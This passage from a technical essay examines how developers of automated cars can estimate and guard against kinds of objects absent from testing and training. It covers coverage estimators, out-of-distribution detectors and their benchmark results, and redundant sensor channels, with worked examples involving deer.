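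Böhme tested the approach on six programs, with 8.2 months of fuzzing in total, and reported fairly low bias that decreased as the number of inputs grew. In his main example, however, AFL had found 4,944 paths after 12 hours, and Chao's formula adds about 1,430, for a total of roughly 6,370. After a week AFL had found 5,392, and the formula gave a total of 5,408. If the later total is right, the earlier one, which was supposed to be a lower bound, was almost 1,000 too high.

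One likely reason is that AFL doesn't sample at random. It builds on inputs that reached new paths, so its chances of reaching a given path change as it runs. In one case, the forecast after ten minutes was that 71.7 per cent of program statements would be covered five minutes later, but the actual share was 83.3 per cent. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this problem adaptive bias and propose estimators that allow for it. Road testers create the same problem when they send cars back to places where something odd happened.

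Dependence between parts of a program causes another error. One line of code often runs only if another has run, so a single input can add a chain of new elements to the count. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) finds that the Good–Turing estimate then overstates the risk, which can keep engineers testing longer than necessary.

The accuracy of these estimators is hard to judge because nobody knows how much of a large program is reachable. In *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) plan to test 12 of them on artificial programs built so that the reachable parts are known. For 32 real programs, they propose grouping the inputs by longer or shorter stretches of time and checking whether the estimate stays about the same, as a reliable one should. A driving team could run this check on its own data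 by grouping encounters by day and then by week.

### Is a collection of driving scenarios complete?

Developers who test with recorded scenarios face a similar question about when to stop. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) measures how much of a dataset its scenario categories describe. The dataset contains more than 40,000 km of driving, recorded by drones above six stretches of German motorway. About 75 per cent of all moments belonged to at least one of ten categories, such as "cut-in in front" and "approaching slower vehicle".

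Adding one more category, "no leading vehicle", raises coverage to 100 per cent. A deer on an empty motorway would then count as covered. De Gelder and colleagues acknowledge that two categories, "on a motorway" and "not on a motorway", would also give full coverage. They distinguish coverage from completeness, which concerns whether the data contain all relevant details of the domain, and leave a measure of completeness to future research.

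The Good–Turing formula doesn't fill this gap by itself. The rarest of the ten categories occurs 819 times in the data, so no category appears just once and the estimate is zero. The zero results from the broad categories, which a program extracted according to fixed descriptions, and doesn't measure what else happens on motorways. To get a useful estimate, people would have to examine the moments that fit no category, or fit one badly, and sort them into new kinds.

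Rueß and Burton describe a procedure that automatically clusters recorded driving into types and then checks whether the set of types is complete. The choice of features also limits this check. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, notes that the coverage claimed for such clusters depends on whether the features describing each scenario are complete. If the features are speed and distance, a deer and a slow motorcycle may end up in the same cluster. *scenario.center* (2024), which describes a scenario database, states that the completeness of its scheme can only be approximated from common use cases.

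Adee and colleagues' search for unknown triggering conditions in lidar data comes closer to what an estimate needs. Their counts for the conditions they suggest can't be used for Good–Turing estimation, because they come only from flagged scenes. If the experts instead sorted a random sample of missed objects by cause, they could estimate the chance that the next miss would have a cause they hadn't yet recorded.

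### Extrapolating from near misses

Extreme value theory uses measurements instead of kinds. It estimates how often a quantity will go beyond anything on record from the way its largest values thin out. Above a high threshold u, the excess often follows

P(X > u + y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−y/σ).

Suppose a car has come within one second of hitting something 1,000 times. The gap was on average 0.2 seconds short of one second, and in a collision it would be the full second short. With ξ = 0, the formula predicts about 7 collisions in 1,000 such encounters, compared with about 2 for ξ = −0.1 and about 12 for ξ = 0.1. Near misses are far more common than collisions, so a team can make this estimate early, but small changes in the fitted shape ξ alter it severalfold.

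*Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) applies the method outside driving, comparing it with other statistical methods on programs that include a password check. Whether the method can account for unseen kinds depends largely on what is measured. A radar that records the gap to any solid object will include near misses with deer, while a system that measures gaps only to objects it has classified will leave them out. Even with the radar, a fit dominated by near misses with cars may not describe animals that jump into the road.

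### What failure-free driving adds to prior belief

Another approach combines test results with what engineers believed beforehand, and assumes the worst wherever those beliefs are vague. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas mention older work that turns a prior estimate of the number of defects into a worst-case failure rate. The reasoning also applies to kinds of encounter. A kind with probability p stays unseen after n encounters with probability of about e^(−pn), so it adds pe^(−pn) to the expected unseen share. This is largest when p = 1 ÷ n. If there are N kinds altogether, the expected unseen share is at most

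N ÷ (en), where e ≈ 2.718.

For 430 kinds and 20,000 encounters, the bound is 0.8 per cent. For 100,000 kinds and the same number of encounters, it is more than 100 per cent, so it is useless. Calculating the bound requires a maximum for the number of kinds, N, but Chao's formula gives only a minimum.

Conservative Bayesian inference applies the same caution to the overall failure rate. Engineers state one belief that they can defend, for example that with probability θ the car has at most ε collisions per kilometre. They then look for the distribution of belief that fits this statement and gives the least confidence in the car. For a less strict target rate p, it puts the probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p, where a car that fails the target has the best chance of passing the test. After n kilometres without a collision, the confidence that the car meets the target is at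 least

θe^(−εn) ÷ (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)).

Suppose the target is again 3.85 million km between collisions, and the engineers believe the car is at least ten times as safe as that. If they start with 90 per cent confidence in this belief, they reach 95 per cent confidence in the target after about 3.2 million km of driving, compared with 11.5 million km in the ordinary test. If they start with 50 per cent confidence, they need about 12.6 million km, slightly more than in the ordinary test.

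The engineers' 90 per cent belief includes their confidence that they have forgotten no important kind of situation. The method takes this figure as given, though it makes cautious assumptions about everything else. If the engineers never considered deer and the test roads have none, collision-free driving will raise their confidence without testing their mistaken assumption that they had covered everything important.

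## Can a model tell that it faces something new?

Even if developers search carefully before release, a car will sometimes meet a kind of object that was absent from its training. It could still respond sensibly if it recognised that the object was new, even without knowing what it was. Rueß and Burton suggest that an automatic braking system could attach a confidence level to the position, motion and category of each object around the car. This confidence level is useful for familiar objects but can be misleading for an unfamiliar one, such as a deer, because of how a classifier calculates it.

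### Why a classifier can be confident about a deer

Researchers call a program with a fixed list of categories, like the camera car's, a closed-set classifier. It first calculates features, which are numbers that summarise the image, and then uses them to give each category a score. A formula called softmax turns the scores s₁ to s_K into probabilities:

p_k = e^(s_k) ÷ (e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_K)).

An image of a deer might produce these figures:

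| Category | Score | Probability | Score × 3 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "None" | 2 | 78.6% | 6 | 98.9% |
| "Pedestrian" | 0.5 | 17.5% | 1.5 | 1.1% |
| "Car" | −1 | 3.9% | −3 | 0.01% |

Softmax divides by the total, so the probabilities of the listed classes always add up to 100 per cent, leaving none for objects outside the list. Tripling the scores can raise the top probability from 79 to 99 per cent without any new information about the object. This can happen in practice because the scores are usually weighted sums of the image's features, and features three times as strong give scores about three times as large.

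*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that has learned only to tell cats from dogs. It may confidently label an aeroplane a cat or a dog if the aeroplane has a feature that separates the two animals, such as a pointed outline. Training gave the classifier no reason to learn what separates both animals from aeroplanes.

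### How novelty detectors work

A novelty detector flags inputs unlike those the model was trained on. Most researchers call this task "out-of-distribution detection". The detector calculates a score S(x) for an input x and compares it with a threshold λ. If S(x) ≥ λ, it accepts the input as familiar; otherwise it flags the input. Developers can set λ using familiar inputs alone, for example so that 95 per cent of them pass.

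The simplest detector uses the highest softmax probability as S(x). It raises an alarm when the classifier spreads its probability over several categories, but not for the deer above. An energy score uses the sum that softmax divides by:

S(x) = ln(e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_K)).

The energy score preserves information that softmax discards. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so 2, 0.5 and −1 give the same probabilities as −8, −9.5 and −11, but the energy score falls from 2.2 to −7.8. An object that matches every category badly can therefore trigger an alarm. But tripling the original scores raises the energy score to 6.0, so this detector also rates the deer with the stronger features as more familiar.

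Other detectors ignore the category scores and measure distance between features. Developers calculate the average features μ_c of each category c in the training data, and how much the features vary around it, which they record in a matrix Σ. For an input with features z, the Mahalanobis score is

S(x) = −min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

The matrix gives a difference more weight in a feature that varies little. If one feature of pedestrians has a standard deviation of 1 and another has 10, a difference of 5 units adds 25 to the squared distance for the first feature and 0.25 for the second. A nearest-neighbour detector measures the distance to the closest training examples instead of to an average.

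An ensemble is a set of models trained separately, often on different parts of the data. The models tend to agree where they had plenty of examples and to disagree where they had few. *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions* (Eilers, Burton and colleagues, 2023) studies this with programs that learn by trial and error how to move through a simple grid. Disagreement can also be harmless, for example when an obstacle is equally easy to pass on the left and on the right. The method therefore finds the most similar familiar situation and subtracts the disagreement there from the disagreement in the current situation. If the models split evenly between left and right in both, the difference is zero and the method raises no alarm.

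An ensemble detects a shortage of data, which is not quite the same as novelty. Li and colleagues point out that with unlimited familiar data, the ensemble's models would all agree, even about objects absent from that data. In their experiment with three categories, a related method became worse at detecting new categories as the training data grew.

Reconstruction-based detectors compress an image into a small set of numbers and then rebuild it. A model trained only on familiar images usually rebuilds those well, so a large error suggests something new. Related generative models estimate how probable an image is among familiar ones. Li and colleagues use a simple example to show why this can go wrong as a test for novelty. Familiar values follow a bell curve around 0, and new values follow one of the same width around 2. A detector that knows the familiar curve exactly rates a random familiar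 value as more familiar than a random new one in about 86 per cent of pairs. A badly wrong model that places the familiar curve far to the left does so in about 92 per cent, because it treats lower values as more familiar. The less accurate model is the better detector here, but nobody can know that without knowing on which side the new values lie.

Finally, developers can build an open-set classifier, which can reject an input. One way is to add a category for "anything else" and train the classifier on varied other objects. The camera car's "none" is not such a category, because it means there is nothing to brake for. Li and colleagues trained a small classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but often failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. A team that collects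 moose and cattle for the extra category may therefore happen to cover deer as well, but not smoke.

In a variant called outlier exposure, developers add no extra category but train the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the listed categories whenever it receives one of the other objects. In Li and colleagues' tests, this improved detection on most sets of new categories but reduced accuracy by more than 10 per cent on familiar objects in altered conditions, such as noisy images. A car using this method could recognise fewer pedestrians in bad weather.

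### Checking the circumstances instead of the image

A different kind of monitor checks where and how someone is using the model. *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI* (Kläs, 2018) separates three sources of uncertainty. Model fit covers the errors that remain even with good, familiar inputs. Data quality covers the additional errors from poor inputs, such as images from a dirty camera. Scope compliance concerns whether the model is working in the conditions its developers trained and validated it for.

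An uncertainty wrapper is a component that estimates these uncertainties from outside the classifier. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) describes how a decision tree divides the intended scope into regions of similar uncertainty, such as "rain at night", and gives each region an error estimate with a statistical guarantee. Another part of the wrapper uses factors such as the vehicle's location to estimate the probability that the model is outside its scope. The wrapper combines the two estimates. If it counts every out-of-scope answer as wrong, an error estimate of 2 per cent and a 10 per cent chance of being out of scope give a total uncertainty of 1 − 0.98 × 0.90, or about 12 per cent.

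This can protect against some unseen kinds without anyone having to name them. If developers validated a car only in Germany and somebody ships it to Australia, the wrapper can flag the car as out of scope before it meets a kangaroo. But the wrapper checks only the factors that people chose, so it would accept a deer on a dry German road in daylight. Similarly, a wrapper around the chest X-ray classifier that checked the hospital, the machine and the patient's age would have accepted the first COVID-19 patients. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) mentions a comparison in which wrappers proved especially useful when training data were limited. Kläs, one of the two people who made that comparison, also helped develop the method.

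### Results on images

In the usual image test, the familiar examples come from ImageNet, a collection of images in 1,000 categories, and the new examples come from elsewhere. Testers set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95 per cent of the familiar images and raises false alarms on the other 5 per cent. They then report the share of new images that it wrongly accepts. Researchers call this the false positive rate because they count "familiar" as the positive result, but to a safety engineer it is the share of new objects the detector misses.

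Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, ran 21 detectors on a large image classifier called EVA-02. The table gives the best result for some of the test sets, all with 5 per cent false alarms:

| Test set | New images | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | Plants | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | Varied objects, mostly distant from the familiar categories | 5.8% |
| Textures | Close-up patterns | 21.2% |
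| NINCO | Similar objects that people checked by hand | 16.9% |
| SSB-Hard | Similar categories from a larger version of ImageNet | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Objects that people had mistaken for familiar ones | 65.0% |

Objects that resemble the training categories are generally harder to detect as new, though there are exceptions. One reason for the exceptions is that several older test sets, including Textures, contain images of categories the model was trained on, so a detector that correctly accepts such an image is scored as wrong.

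Fi-ImageNet-1k comes from mistakes in ImageNet. A relabelling project had left 2,597 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images without a category. Two annotators compared each of these with similar categories, using a reverse image search and a description from a language model, and a third joined when they disagreed. They kept 655 images in which they could identify an object outside the list, such as a Denison barb, a small fish labelled "electric ray" in ImageNet. Because somebody had already mistaken each of these objects for a familiar one, 65 per cent is a better guide to difficult cases than to new objects in general. The small number of images matters less, since it adds a margin of error of under 4 percentage points either way.

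The table also overstates how well a detector would work in practice, because it shows the best of 21 for each kind of novelty, whereas a developer has to choose one before release without knowing which kinds will appear. *DAVIS* (Hassan, 2026) compared nine established methods on several image classifiers and averaged the results over five test sets. One method, ASH-S, missed 32 per cent of new images on the classifier DenseNet-121 and 99 per cent on EfficientNet-b0. The energy score missed 53 and 81 per cent respectively.

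A more accurate classifier isn't necessarily a better basis for a detector either. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors on 56 classifiers with the same structure and training images but different training methods. Detection improved as accuracy rose to about 76 per cent, the level of the standard classifier, and then declined slightly. Some of the methods that raise accuracy, such as training on blends of two images, compress the features, so those of familiar and new images overlap more. No detector was best for every classifier.

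### Results on road scenes

In tests on road scenes, a detector has to find an unfamiliar object within the image, not just give the whole image one label. *SAFe* (2026) uses a typical design. It trains its models on Cityscapes, a collection of street images in which people have assigned the pixels to 19 categories, and the test images contain objects from outside those categories. One track of the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark has larger objects anywhere in the scene, and another has small obstacles on the road.

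Here the testers set the threshold so that the detector finds 95 per cent of the unfamiliar pixels, and report the share of ordinary pixels that it flags. This share is a false-alarm rate, unlike the figure in the image tests. On the track with larger objects, *LARAD* (2026) reports 2.51 per cent, compared with 1.98 per cent for the best earlier method. On Fishyscapes Static, where testers insert unfamiliar objects into street images, it reports 0.04 per cent. The method does less well on a set with many very small obstacles, because it relies on the layout of the scene. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports 0.06 per cent on that set.

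These figures look far better than those for images, but they are percentages of pixels. In an image of two million pixels, a false-alarm rate of 2.5 per cent means about 50,000 wrongly flagged pixels, which could form one patch or hundreds. A detector can also miss most objects and still have a high detection rate. If a test set contains a fallen container covering 95,000 pixels and 50 bricks of 100 pixels each, a detector that finds only the container has found 95 per cent of the unfamiliar pixels but 2 per cent of the objects. *OoDDINO* therefore adds measures that compare each object with the area the detector marked.

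Both types of test use new objects that somebody thought to collect. The tests therefore show how a detector responds to kinds that are new to the model but known to the testers. Kinds that are also new to the testers may be easier or harder to detect.

### When almost everything is familiar

Test sets contain thousands of new objects, but on the road such objects are rare. Suppose that 1 object in 10,000 is new, and that a detector finds 95 per cent of new objects and raises false alarms for 5 per cent of familiar ones. Among a million objects the result would be:

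| | Objects | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| New | 100 | 95 |
| Familiar | 999,900 | 49,995 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,090 |

Only about one alarm in 527 is correct. If the car meets ten objects a minute, it has a false alarm every two minutes on average. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01 per cent, or one in 10,500 familiar objects, while the detector still found as many new objects. A detector that matched the best result on Fi-ImageNet-1k would raise just as many false alarms but find only 35 of the 100 new objects.

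Many papers also report the AUROC, which is the chance that a detector scores a random familiar input as more familiar than a random new one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that this measure doesn't depend on how common new inputs are. That makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but an engineer can't work out from a high AUROC how many alarms will be correct.

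Combining detectors can help. If three detectors each had the rates above, made errors independently, and raised an alarm only when all three flagged an object, they would find 86 of the 100 new objects with about 125 false alarms. Roughly two alarms in five would be correct. But three detectors that use the same camera image will often make the same mistake, as will one detector applied to the same object in three successive frames. Radar or lidar provides more independent evidence. The acceptable number of false alarms also depends on what the car does after an alarm, since slowing a little is less disruptive than stopping.

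### Is detection possible in principle?

Fang and colleagues' paper extends results they first published in 2022. They call detection learnable if an algorithm trained only on familiar inputs can approach the lowest achievable error as it receives more of them. The algorithm must do this for every case in a stated class, where each case has its own familiar inputs, new inputs and proportion of the two.

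Without restrictions on the cases, they prove that no such algorithm exists. One obstacle is that familiar and new kinds of object can look the same. For example, a pedestrian in a brown coat and a deer may be equally likely to appear as the same blurred brown shape. The best rule accepts the shape as a pedestrian where deer are rare, but raises an alarm where deer outnumber pedestrians. The training data contain only pedestrians and look the same in both places, so no algorithm can choose the right rule for both.

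Detection can fail even if familiar and new inputs never overlap, because a finite set of examples doesn't show exactly where the familiar region ends. An unusual shape just beyond all the examples could be an animal or a pedestrian in a carnival costume. Fang and colleagues also find conditions under which detection is learnable, for example when new images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

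Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that the usual definition of learnability is too strict. That definition, uniform learnability, requires a number of examples fixed in advance to be enough for every case. Non-uniform learnability still requires the algorithm to reach a good detector, but allows some cases to need far more examples than others. Under this weaker requirement, several of the negative results become positive.

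Detection is most clearly possible when every new input lies more than a distance τ from every familiar one. A detector can then accept any input within τ of a training example and raise an alarm for all others. It never accepts a new input, and its false alarms become rarer as training examples fill the familiar region. If this region also has a limited width, a fixed number of examples is enough for uniform learnability. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that a lack of overlap between new and familiar inputs isn't enough for learnability, even under the weaker definition.

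The positive result gives limited practical reassurance. Filling a region ten times as wide as τ takes roughly 100 examples with two features but ten billion with ten, and image classifiers use hundreds of features. Developers also don't know τ for kinds of situation they have never considered. The result does help explain why new kinds far from the training data are easier to detect, and it gives developers a specific assumption to examine.

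### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that most detectors do not directly measure whether an input belongs to a new kind. A confidence score measures the classifier's uncertainty about which listed category to choose, and a distance score measures how unusual the features are. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. Training had not required the classifier to distinguish dogs from cats, so their features overlapped, and the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing.

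Detectors can also mistake familiar images for new ones. When a picture shows a desk, a lamp and a cup, the classifier splits its confidence because several labels are correct. Li and colleagues tested whether detectors could distinguish such pictures from pictures of new kinds, and confidence-based detectors reached an AUROC of only about 0.6. Combining confidence and distance helped on some test sets but not others.

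They also trained a simple classifier to separate familiar from new images using the main model's features and examples of both. Real detectors have no examples of the new images before release, so they treat any error this classifier still makes as irreducible. Another experiment kept only the features that best separated a particular set of new images. This improved the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best features for one set made detection worse on others, so a developer can't choose them without knowing what kind of new images to expect.

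One reply is that "irreducible" applies to the model's final features and to classifiers that draw a flat boundary through them. A radar or a second model may supply information that those features lack. Another reply draws on Eilers and colleagues, who argue that detection helps safety only if it identifies novelty that increases risk, early enough and accurately enough for the system to reach a safe state. By this standard, an unfamiliar flower on the verge needs no alarm, but an alarm for a familiar object can be useful. If the classifier can't distinguish a rubbish bin from a child, there is reason for the car to slow down, even though a benchmark counts the alarm as false.

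These replies support using detectors as one protection among several. They don't answer the objection in the case of the deer that the classifier labels "none" with 99 per cent confidence, because the confidence and the risk are both high.

### Does far more training data solve the problem?

A model trained on much of the internet will have processed pictures of deer, smoke and kangaroos. Li and colleagues agree that such training usually improves detection, because the model learns more varied features. But even the largest model they tested, DINOv2, had more than 5 per cent irreducible error on a set of similar new objects. Rozumnyi and colleagues found similarly slow improvement on their difficult images. The best detector missed 80.2 per cent of them on ResNet-50, a classifier with 26 million adjustable values, and 64.4 per cent on DINOv3, which has 6.7 billion.

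Vision-language models learn from images paired with text. They convert an image and a phrase into two lists of numbers and compare the lists to measure how well the phrase fits the image. To classify an image, a user supplies candidate names and the model picks the best match. The vocabulary is open because the user can add a name such as "deer" without retraining the model.

The similarity a between the image and each name also provides a novelty score. Developers add a second list with names of things outside the familiar categories, and calculate

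S(x) = (sum of a over familiar names) ÷ (sum of a over all names).

S(x) is very sensitive to small differences in the raw similarity c, because a = e^(100c). If "pedestrian" has c = 0.28 and is the only name on the lists, S(x) is 1. Adding "deer" with c = 0.30 reduces S(x) to 0.12, which is low enough to trigger an alarm under most thresholds.

The difficulty is to choose the second list. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried several lists on their 655 difficult images, with these results for a model called SigLIP 2, again with 5 per cent false alarms:

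| Additional names | Share of new images missed |
|---|---|
| None | 71.8% |
| 5,000 dictionary words far from the familiar categories | 68.9% |
| 500 plausible outliers from a language model | 64.6% |
| About 19,600 close relatives of familiar categories, from a language model | 51.3% |
| The correct names of all 522 new kinds | 6.0% |

With the correct names, the model separates most of the images, so in this test its features are good enough and its vocabulary limits it. This partly answers Li and colleagues' argument about features. The original difficulty remains, though, because somebody has to supply the names. A language model can add animals that engineers forgot, but in 2018 it couldn't have suggested COVID-19.

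Novel objects that resemble familiar ones are also hard to detect with other lists. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) proposes a new way to choose the additional names. Its method misses 60.9 per cent of the similar objects in NINCO and 18.2 per cent of the images in Textures. With a different set of familiar categories, it misses 60.1 per cent of similar objects and only 0.01 per cent of handwritten digits.

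Vision-language models have produced useful detectors for road scenes but no clear breakthrough. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of 2.89 per cent on SegmentMeIfYouCan's larger objects, and *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports 2.3 per cent on Fishyscapes Static. Neither beats the best results given earlier, although the first has the practical advantage of needing no retraining.

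Open-vocabulary detectors use the same connection between pictures and words to locate objects that a user names, so they too depend on someone choosing the names. An end-to-end driving model turns sensor data directly into steering and braking, without a list of names. An unseen kind then leads to a wrong manoeuvre instead of a wrong label, and the benchmarks above don't measure manoeuvres.

### Was it really absent from training?

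A test of novelty assumes that the model has never learned from examples of the supposedly new kind. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of road datasets, uses the same criterion to distinguish anomalies, which are absent from the training data, from obstacles, which are present in it. For a small classifier, a developer can check this by looking through the training images. DINOv3 learned from about 1.7 billion images before anyone gave it ImageNet's labels, so "deer" can be missing from the list of labels even though the model has processed thousands of pictures of deer.

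To confirm that a kind is absent from the training data, someone would have to search every image, including those where it appears as a small shape in the background that no caption mentions. Outsiders often can't search at all, because companies don't always publish their training data. An automatic search makes mistakes and needs a description of what to look for.

Careful human checks are unreliable too. Experts relabelling ImageNet marked 474 images as containing nothing from its 1,000 categories. Annotators for Rozumnyi and colleagues re-examined these images and found an object from those categories in 197 of them (42 per cent).

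Such mistakes can reverse a result. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, examines a test with scanned documents in which memos served as the new kind. The detector's AUROC was 0.326, much worse than guessing. But the model had been trained on memos, and the detector's own familiar examples included them, so accepting them was correct. After Balachandran deleted the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

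Tests can also make a detector look better than it is when it uses a large pretrained model. If the model has learned detailed features of deer from the internet, it may easily separate deer from pedestrians, and a test with deer will then overstate how well it detects something truly new. Learning about deer is good for the car's safety, but the test result can't be applied to kinds of things that nobody had photographed when training ended.

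Dates give firmer evidence that something was absent from training. A model whose training data ended in 2018 can't have learned from X-rays of COVID-19 patients, so X-rays of those patients from 2020 would be a fair test of whether its detector flags a new disease. But developers can run this test only after something new has appeared, and a detector that passed could still miss the next disease if that disease looked more like ordinary pneumonia than COVID-19 does.

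## What keeps a system safe when it does not recognise what it meets?

A car can avoid a deer that its classifier and its novelty detector both miss if another part of its design works without recognising the animal. Gansch and Adee put prevention first among the four groups of remedies described earlier (prevention, removal, tolerance and forecasting), because uncertainty that never arises needs no further measures. They expect prevention and removal to leave gaps on open roads, so a car also needs tolerance, although they have doubts about how well tolerance handles ontological uncertainty.

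These doubts apply most strongly to measures that depend on a list of objects. Engineers who have never thought of deer still know that a car shouldn't drive into anything solid and that it stops sooner at low speed. They can build this general knowledge into the design.

### A narrower domain

Restricting the operational design domain is a form of prevention. In *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, Werling, an engineer at BMW, and colleagues describe the safety work behind a system that drives only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h. For a stationary obstacle, they calculate the distance at which the car must react as

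d = v² ÷ (2a) + vT + m,

where v is the speed, a the braking deceleration, T the delay before braking and m a safety margin. With their deceleration of 7 m/s², a delay of half a second and a margin of one metre, d is 29 metres at 60 km/h and 112 metres at 130 km/h. The formula doesn't mention what the obstacle is, so the lower speed helps with a deer as much as with a parked car.

In a traffic jam, the vehicle in front also gives some protection. Werling and colleagues consider a falling tree, which endangers the automated car only if it lands in the gap between the two vehicles. Assuming that one tree falls on a German motorway every five years, they estimate 0.6 severe injuries per billion hours of automated driving. In their example, human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries over the same number of hours, so Werling and colleagues accept the risk without designing a response to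 falling trees. The vehicle in front would give the same protection against a falling refrigerator, but less against an object already lying on the road, because its driver may swerve around the object at the last moment.

A self-driving car's operating domain can exclude only conditions that the car can check, such as rain, speed or its position on a map. A car kept out of forests can still meet a deer in a suburb. Restricting the domain also makes the car less useful, and the protection shrinks if the makers later widen the domain. If the target is to be safer than human drivers, the restriction can also make that target stricter, because human drivers may have few accidents in the smaller domain.

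### Detecting that something is there

A car can brake for an object without identifying it. A program can estimate the road surface from lidar points and treat anything that rises above it as an obstacle. It can detect a deer this way even if no one has made a label for deer, because the deer still reflects laser light.

Free-space detection goes further by looking for places where the car can safely drive. One common method, an occupancy grid, divides the surroundings into small squares and marks each as free, occupied or unobserved. A car that enters only free squares stays out of the unobserved squares as well as the occupied ones. A hole in the road may return no laser light, but the car would still avoid it.

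Free-space detection also depends on assumptions about what makes a place safe. Black ice looks like free road. A fire hose may be too low for the program to count as an obstacle, and lowering the height threshold would make the car brake for leaves. Smoke can appear solid to the lidar or hide a solid object. Werling and colleagues report that radar and lidar programs also sometimes struggle to separate stationary objects from the background, and both may miss the same object.

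The grid also doesn't show what an object will do next. Suppose a deer 10 metres from the lane runs towards it at 10 metres per second. The deer reaches the lane after one second, when a car at 60 km/h has travelled 17 metres. If it enters the lane 20 metres ahead of where the car started, the car can't stop in time, even though the lane was free when the car last checked it. A driver who recognised the deer would have slowed down earlier, knowing that deer run into the road. Uber's software in Tempe was built on the opposite assumption, that unknown objects stay where they are. A car without a category for an object needs a cautious assumption about how fast that object could move.

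### Guards around the learned component

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that nobody can currently understand a trained model well enough to show that it almost never fails. They therefore want to rely on the model as little as possible and surround it with simpler components called guards. A guard monitors the running system and intervenes if necessary. Some guards are conventionally engineered, with rules that engineers wrote and can analyse in full.

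The simplest safeguards don't depend on perception. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping assistant with a limit on how strongly it can steer. Even if the camera mistakes a strip of fresh tar for a lane marking, the car can't swerve violently, and the driver can correct a gentle error. This safeguard depends on an attentive driver, so it doesn't work for more automated cars. It also doesn't stop a car from driving straight into a deer.

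A guard that brakes for obstacles has to detect them, and Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this usually requires machine learning. They propose several layers of guards. The first may use a trained model to perceive the road, simpler or different systems guard that model in turn, and the last layer is conventionally engineered. They expect this design to give strong assurance for the whole system without relying on strong assumptions about its learned parts.

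They also point out that a system can tolerate errors only if its safety requirements are defined well enough for it to recognise an error. If the camera car's guard checks only that the car brakes for every pedestrian, it will allow the car to hit the deer. If the guard instead checks that the car never enters space that the sensors haven't found free, it may prevent the collision. The guard's requirement therefore has to be broader than the model's list of categories, and the guard's own sensors have to register the deer.

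Werling and colleagues describe a comparable design. One part of the software handles ordinary driving, including comfort. Three separate channels, using a camera, lidar and radar, each check the distance to objects in the lane. The car makes an emergency stop if at least two channels request one. The checks are deliberately simple, but they rely on object tracking that uses neural networks, so they too may depend on which objects appeared in training.

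### Redundant channels and shared ignorance

Requiring two channels out of three to agree means that one channel can miss a pedestrian without causing a collision, and one false detection can't stop the car. Werling and colleagues also use the design to reduce the amount of test data. In a simplified example, three sensors encounter 1,000 pedestrians and miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. To allow for the small sample, they estimate each miss probability as (misses + 1) ÷ (encounters + 2), which gives 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The system fails if at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian, which has the probability

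p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011.

Reaching the same estimate by testing only the complete system would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure. The design therefore reduces the data needed by a factor of about 100. This assumes that the sensors miss pedestrians independently, that the 1,000 encounters represent those in later use, and that nothing else in the system is uncertain.

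Independence is the assumption that an unseen kind is most likely to break. Suppose each channel misses 1 familiar object in 1,000. At least two channels miss the same object about 3 times in a million (3 × 0.001²). Now suppose that 1 object in 10,000 belongs to a kind that none of the channels can register. These objects add 100 failures per million, for a total of about 103. The table shows how much better channels would help:

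| Share of objects that no channel can register | Failures per million objects if each channel misses 1 familiar object in 1,000 | Failures per million objects if each channel misses 1 familiar object in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.03 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4 | 1.03 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 13 | 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 103 | 100 |

Making every channel ten times better removes 99 per cent of the failures in the top row but only about 3 per cent in the bottom row.

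A small test would probably not reveal the problem. If 1 object in 10,000 belongs to such a kind, there is a 90 per cent chance that 1,000 random encounters include none, whereas 100,000 encounters would include about ten. Skipping the larger test saves data, but that test would probably have exposed the shared gap. In Werling and colleagues' example, all 1,000 encounters are with pedestrians, so even a longer test with only pedestrians would include no deer.

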